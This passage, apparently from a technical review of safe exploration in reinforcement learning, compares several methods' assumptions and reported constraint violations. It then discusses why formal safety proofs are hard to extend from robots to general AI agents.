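| LoSBO variant, Menn and colleagues | Real car | Steering parameters | Assumed slope limit and noise bound; some readings were false | None in 28 rounds |
| Local averages, Baumann and colleagues | Simulated 7-joint arm | 2 weights | Assumed slope limit and a noise bound for one input at a time | Not reported |
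| ActSafe with GPs, As and colleagues | Simulated pendulum and cart | Dynamics model | Penalty on the worst of several sampled paths | No cost in 10 episodes |
| ActSafe with images, As and colleagues | Simulated navigation | 750,000 policy parameters | Tuned penalty for disagreement between networks | Fewer than the baselines |
| SOOPER, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Real race car | Neural network policy | Cost tracking and a fallback policy | Average cost within the limit in 5 runs |

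The violation counts measure different things, and a crash-free flight, a score above a threshold and an average cost within a budget are not equally strong results. The hardware tests are also small, and failures do occur in larger simulation studies, including Shinde and colleagues' study of their method for continuous spaces.

### Extending the proofs to general AI agents

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for guaranteeing the safety of AI systems in general, using a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* cites the proposal to support its claim that learning agents can't risk catastrophic actions, but its own proof covers a much narrower case.

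For a robot, the world model can be a physics simulator with bounded error. An agent that negotiates with people or runs software on the internet has no comparable simulator, and nobody knows how to bound the error of a model of human behaviour.

The proofs also need a distance under which similar actions have similar results. Changing one character in a computer command can make it delete an entire disk instead of a single folder, so a slope bound based on the number of changed characters would certify almost nothing. A neural network can map commands or images into a space with a more useful distance, as SOOPER's image encoder does, but someone would still have to prove a slope or norm bound in that space.

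Some constraints on an agent are easy to write formally, such as a limit on the size of each payment, which a program can enforce without learning anything about the world. But "Do not deceive the user" has no agreed safety function $g$ that a sensor could measure. Even for robots, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* leaves to future work both constraints on individual states that hold with high probability and learning from one continuous run without resets. An agent in the real world would often face both problems, since it can't undo a sent message or reset its environment.
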